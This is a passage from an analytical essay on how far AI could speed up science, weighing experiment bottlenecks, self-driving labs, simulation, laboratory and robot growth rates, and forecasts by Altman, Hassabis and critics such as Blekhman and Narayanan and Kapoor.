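Physical inputs therefore have to grow, or be used more efficiently, in three of the five rows. With ρ at −0.3, the effective input has to double about every two years, a 32-fold rise over the decade. If scientists learned three times as much from each experiment, and simulations replaced two-thirds of all experiments, laboratories would have to grow only about 3.6-fold.

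### Better-designed experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments are the bottleneck, it will be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choose them and analyse the results. They do not estimate how much this would increase the value of each experiment.

Researchers have made some measurements of self-driving laboratories, in which machine learning chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two measures. The acceleration factor is how many times faster an algorithm reaches a given result than a reference method does. If the algorithm finds a bright enough material in 20 experiments and random choice takes 100, the factor is 5. The enhancement factor is how much better the algorithm's best result is than the reference method's.

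Adesiji and colleagues find that published enhancement factors differ by more than a hundredfold but consistently peak at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, where a dimension is a quantity the laboratory can vary. For a recipe with five adjustable quantities, the peak would come after 50 to 100 experiments. This makes sense because the algorithm has little data at the start, and the reference method has time to catch up later.

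Such figures are weak evidence of superhuman experimental design, because an algorithm can easily beat random choice without beating a good scientist. Scientists also make the hardest choices before the algorithm starts, when they set its goal and the range of recipes. For example, a laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make a lead-free nanomaterial brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's article *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The algorithm adjusted the proportions, temperature and reaction time after each round, but the researchers had picked the starting materials and the property to improve.

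A good design must also be one the laboratory can carry out. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment under the essay, Robin suggested testing drugs on cells taken directly from eye tissue, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was available and quicker.

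The same reader proposes a way to measure whether AI chooses experiments well. A laboratory would test the AI's highest-ranked candidates along with two or three that it ranks lower, and repeat this over many screens. If the top candidates succeeded no more often than the others, the ranking would have added nothing to the value of each experiment. If they succeeded three times as often, a forecaster could treat that as a threefold gain in physical inputs for this kind of work. The share of candidates that succeed today limits the gain, as it does for perfect designs in Agrawal and colleagues' model.

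### Simulation in place of experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace physical experiments in some fields, including synthetic biology, biochemistry, materials science, robotics and the social sciences. They give one example each from several of these fields but do not estimate how many experiments simulation could replace. If simulations replaced 90 per cent of a field's experiments, the same laboratories could support ten times as much research. A 32-fold gain would require replacing about 97 per cent.

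Their most impressive example is AlphaFold. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research (about 150 million working years) to match what it did in one year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, puts the figure at "a billion years of PhD time", according to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025). Both figures are for determining about 200 million protein structures by experiment. Researchers would never have determined most of them that way, so AlphaFold saved science much less work.

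AlphaFold also replaced only one kind of experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it does not explain why a protein folds as it does, and that laboratory methods show in finer detail the small molecules that attach to proteins, which is essential for developing drugs. AlphaFold also could not have worked without data that experimenters had already collected.

A simulation's reliability depends on what its makers already know. Engineers can train a robot in a simulated room because they know the laws of motion well, and they can check the result on a real robot within minutes. A language model that imitates people in an economic experiment has learned from what people have written. It may reproduce known behaviour accurately, but economists cannot tell whether it is right about a new situation until they test some real people.

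In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accurate predictions can even delay progress. For centuries, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the movements of the planets very well, adding another small circle to a planet's path whenever an observation did not fit. The theory that the planets go round the Sun won because it offered a much simpler explanation, not because it predicted better. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that scientists who rely on AI models will likewise improve their predictions and keep a wrong theory for longer.

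Hassabis is more optimistic. He conjectures that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, simulation might eventually replace experiments in many more fields, including some that seem to need quantum computers. But the conjecture leaves open how much data such an algorithm would need, and scientists would have to collect that data by experiment.

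### More laboratories and more robots

The remaining way to loosen the limit is to run more experiments, first with more people and later with robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the incentive to invest in laboratories will be very strong, but they do not say how fast laboratories will grow.

They do estimate how fast industry could grow. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other things. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. They also calculate the return on a $100,000 robot that replaces workers earning $50,000 a year. The robot can work almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as one worker, so it pays for itself in under six months.

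A factory can use the robots it makes to build another factory, but a laboratory produces results, which may take years to earn anything. Its growth therefore depends on how much of the new output companies and governments choose to spend on research. Since research is only about 3 per cent of the economy, they could expand laboratories faster than the economy grows for some time.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives better evidence on industrial growth. He uses the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. He estimates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. He assumes no new technology or improvement on 2017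 production methods.

The start would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would bid up machinery prices and construction wages. Laboratories would have to compete with the builders of robot factories for machinery and workers, just when AI scientists most needed more equipment.

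Other estimates are faster. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI-directed human labour would raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. Factories run entirely by robots could then copy themselves about once a year. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times as short as a week, which would probably need very small machines that build things atom by atom.

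The table shows how different rates would affect the conservative scenario. The weight on physical inputs is 0.3, as before, and the last two columns give the decade's progress in years of ordinary progress.

| Growth of physical inputs | Rise over ten years | Progress if ρ = −0.3 | Progress if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 171 |
| 3.4% a year, like American research equipment from 1968 to 2019 | 1.4 | 54 | 173 |
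| 17% a year, like spending on chip research in the Full Takeoff Model | 4.8 | 70 | 181 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years, like the factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example | 16 | 88 | 189 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 32 | 100 | 194 |
| None for four years, then doubling every year | 64 | 102 | 196 |
| Doubling every year, like Binder's automated economy | about 1,000 | 160 | 217 |

If ρ is 0, the growth of laboratories makes little difference, and the forecast hardly depends on robots. If ρ is −0.3, a century of progress in a decade requires laboratories to multiply about as fast as factories would in an unprecedented industrial boom. Laboratories that double every year can make up for four years lost to a slow start. But no row of the table comes near a thousand years of progress in a decade.

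These calculations treat all physical inputs as things that robots can make. Robots can build incubators and microscopes, but they cannot supply patients for a clinical trial. Robots also increase the number of experiments completed in a given time much more than they shorten each experiment.

Automated laboratories already let researchers run more experiments in some kinds of work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes a robot called Big Kahuna that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples of battery materials. Researchers can run 5 to 10 times as many experiments with it as they could by hand. Setting up an experiment on the robot used to take a scientist and an engineer weeks, so the laboratory built an AI system, AutoLabs, to translate a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot. AutoLabs shortens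 the setup, but the chemistry takes as long as before.

If every laboratory gained this much, the increase would cover roughly the first five or six years of the doublings needed when ρ is −0.3. But most laboratories have nothing comparable, and Big Kahuna handles standard steps on small samples, whereas much biological work involves animals or fragile tissue. According to AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material*, the robotic laboratories at Argonne, another American national laboratory, could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times. One of Argonne's directors thinks humanoid robots that can move around a laboratory and handle test tubes may be 10 to 15 years away.

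### What Altman and Hassabis have claimed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has mentioned speed-ups well above Amodei's tenfold. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (December 2024) reported his view that each year could be as revolutionary as a decade. Six months later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be a tenfold or a 120-fold speed-up.

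Altman's remark is conditional. He says progress will be very different if such a pace is possible. The preceding sentence is about using AI to speed up AI research, so the remark concerns a field whose experiments run on chips. He does not say how long those experiments would take or how many the company could run. Reading the remark as a forecast for medicine or energy would apply speculation about software to fields with much slower experiments.

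In Altman's scenario, people would build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means. The robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and build more robots. Binder analyses the same loop, but Altman gives no doubling time. Altman also imagines that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, expect high-energy physics to be among the fields that speed up least.

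In March 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, Hassabis said that developing a drug takes ten years on average and asked why AI could not cut this to months, or one day even weeks. Cutting ten years to six months would be a twentyfold speed-up, and cutting it to four weeks would be about a 130-fold speed-up. In September 2025 he said he would like to see drug discovery take months "in the next couple of years" (Bloomberg, *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, 2025).

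Drug discovery, which ends with a promising compound, is only part of the ten years. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, works on designing compounds and predicting whether they are toxic. In an interview reported in Hvylya's *Hassabis outlines a two step strategy for AI to transform drug discovery*, he said he expected a complete drug design system within five to ten years, and described clinical trials and regulation as a separate, harder problem.

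By Amodei's figure, the regulatory process, including trials, takes seven to eight of the ten years, leaving about two and a half for everything before it. If AI cut those two and a half years to three months, a drug would take about 7.8 years, and the whole process would be only 1.3 times faster. Hassabis's figures are therefore consistent with AI speeding up drug design a lot and medicine only a little. They would support a tenfold speed-up of medicine only if trials also became much shorter.

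### Critics who expect little or no speed-up

Some critics expect AI to do much less for science than the heads of AI companies predict. Inference Magazine thinks the rate at which scientists can run experiments will probably limit progress in chip research, robotics and biomedical research. It expects AI to add 3 to 9 per cent a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. That would be fast by historical standards, but well below the 20 per cent or more that economists usually call explosive growth. It limits this view to the near term, because it expects AI eventually to choose experiments better than the best human researchers.

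Blekhman lists the waits that slow biomedical research today. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and the application may fail. Researchers also need approval from ethics committees, data-sharing agreements between universities, and mice with the right genetic make-up, which take many months to breed. Peer review can add years. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. Even if these tasks took no time, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.05 under the fixed-share formula.

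The 5 per cent is an illustration, and it covers only two of the tasks that AI could do, which also include analysing data and writing papers. Many of the waits on the list are queues for human attention. A committee that takes four months to approve a study spends only part of that time reading it, and AI could do much of the reading if the institution let it. These waits are long because of rules and staffing, unlike the months it takes to breed mice.

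Blekhman draws a similar conclusion and recommends that funders decide on proposals within four weeks and journals publish within two weeks. The gain would be useful but modest. A three-year project that waits 15 months for its grant takes 51 months in all. If the funder decided in one month, the project would take 37 months, about 1.4 times as fast.

Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental results in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, and it is now hiring engineers to automate more of the work. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from the laboratory and not from AI. It also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that people will spend heavily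 on laboratories when AI produces more ideas than they can test. But results after 24 hours can show only a drug's early effects, so the company has removed the delays between steps and has not sped up the slow biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI might slow science down. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, which is that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress has been constant or even slowing. Their evidence includes a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s as about equally important. They admit that every measure of progress has flaws, and that the decline in progress per researcher is much clearer than any decline in total progress.

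Their explanation is that scientists have limited attention. When a field publishes many papers, its researchers fall back on the famous ones, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities reward researchers for publishing more papers, which encourages safe projects. AI makes papers easier to produce and could worsen both problems. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth. AI also introduces errors that reviewers rarely catch, and researchers have already found mistakes in how over 600 papers across 30 fields used machine learning.

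MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation already allows for the paradox, mainly by assuming that ideas get harder to find. If that assumption is right, a large enough increase in effort can overcome the difficulty, and AI would provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explanation is at best partly true, because new instruments and new fields keep opening up easier problems. If the growing number of papers is itself the cause, then λ, which measures the return to extra parallel effort, falls as effort rises. A ten-million-fold increase in effort might then achieve little, or even do harm.

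The evidence for crowding comes from human scientists, who compete for jobs and for one another's attention. It probably applies to the next few years, while people still read, review and direct most research. It applies less clearly to AI systems that can read every paper in a field and whose developers reward them for results instead of publications. Such systems could still crowd one another out if copies of the same model all favoured the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this risk when they warn that AI could make scientists as a group less creative.
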